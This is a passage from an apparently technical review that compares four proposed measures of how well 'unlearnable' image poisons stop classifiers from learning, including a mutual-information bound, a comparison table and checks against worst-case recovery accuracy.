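$R$ is the network's error rate on each kind of image, $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty in the labels, and $d$ measures how far apart the clean and poisoned features are. Lower mutual information makes the right-hand side larger, but this is only an upper limit on the clean error, so raising it allows more errors but doesn't guarantee them. For ten equally common classes, $4H(Y)$ is about 9.2, so with the published estimates the limit would be above 6, while an error rate can never exceed 1. This check is rough because the sliced estimates are not the full mutual information, but it suggests that the theorem places no real constraint on the error.

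### How the four compare

| Measure | Depends on the model? | Covers unknown trainers? | Needs clean data? | Evidence offered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable distance | Yes, strongly | No | Yes, a clean training set | Partial agreement with accuracy |
| Certified learnability | Yes, on the owner's surrogate | Only as random draws around the surrogate | Yes, labelled test images | A theorem, and accuracies after fine-tuning |
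| Bayes error | Not in theory, but the estimate depends on a feature extractor | In theory, but only for their errors on perturbed images | Not for the estimate itself | A theorem about the estimate, and low test accuracy |
| Mutual information | Yes | No | Yes, the original of every poisoned image | Rank correlation with the accuracy drop |

In practice, all four measures depend on a particular network, so none removes the main weakness of an accuracy score. Certified learnability comes closest to covering trainers unknown to the data owner, but its guarantee does not cover the networks that a capable trainer would look for.

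The need for clean data matters less, because the owner has the originals and can compute any of these measures before publishing. A trainer with only the poisoned images could compute the Bayes error estimate using someone else's feature extractor, but would learn little from it about accuracy on clean images.

Validating the measures is a bigger problem. All four papers at some point use clean test accuracy to show that their measure or method works, understandably, since accuracy is what the trainer cares about. But if agreement with test accuracy is the only evidence for a measure, nobody can tell whether the measure is right when the two disagree, which is the only time it would be useful.

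One check on mutual information is accuracy with a retrained last layer, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured for five of the poisons in the mutual-information study. The ranking by mutual information lost nearly matches the ranking by usable features kept, although a good measure of unlearnability would give the opposite order. TAP and AR lose the most mutual information and keep the most usable features, while EM loses the least and keeps the fewest. Like plain accuracy, mutual information therefore fails to detect the usable features that remain here.

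Another check is whether mutual information predicts worst-case accuracy, the highest accuracy that any recovery method reaches on a poison. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* tests seven earlier poisons against a range of recovery methods, and their worst-case accuracies range from 88.55% to 93.39%. The rank correlation between a poison's drop in mutual information and its resistance to the best recovery method is exactly 0, compared with about 0.2 for plain accuracy. Neither correlation is precise, because there are only seven poisons and their worst-case accuracies are less than 5 points apart, but mutual information shows no advantage over plain accuracy, the measure it was meant to improve on.
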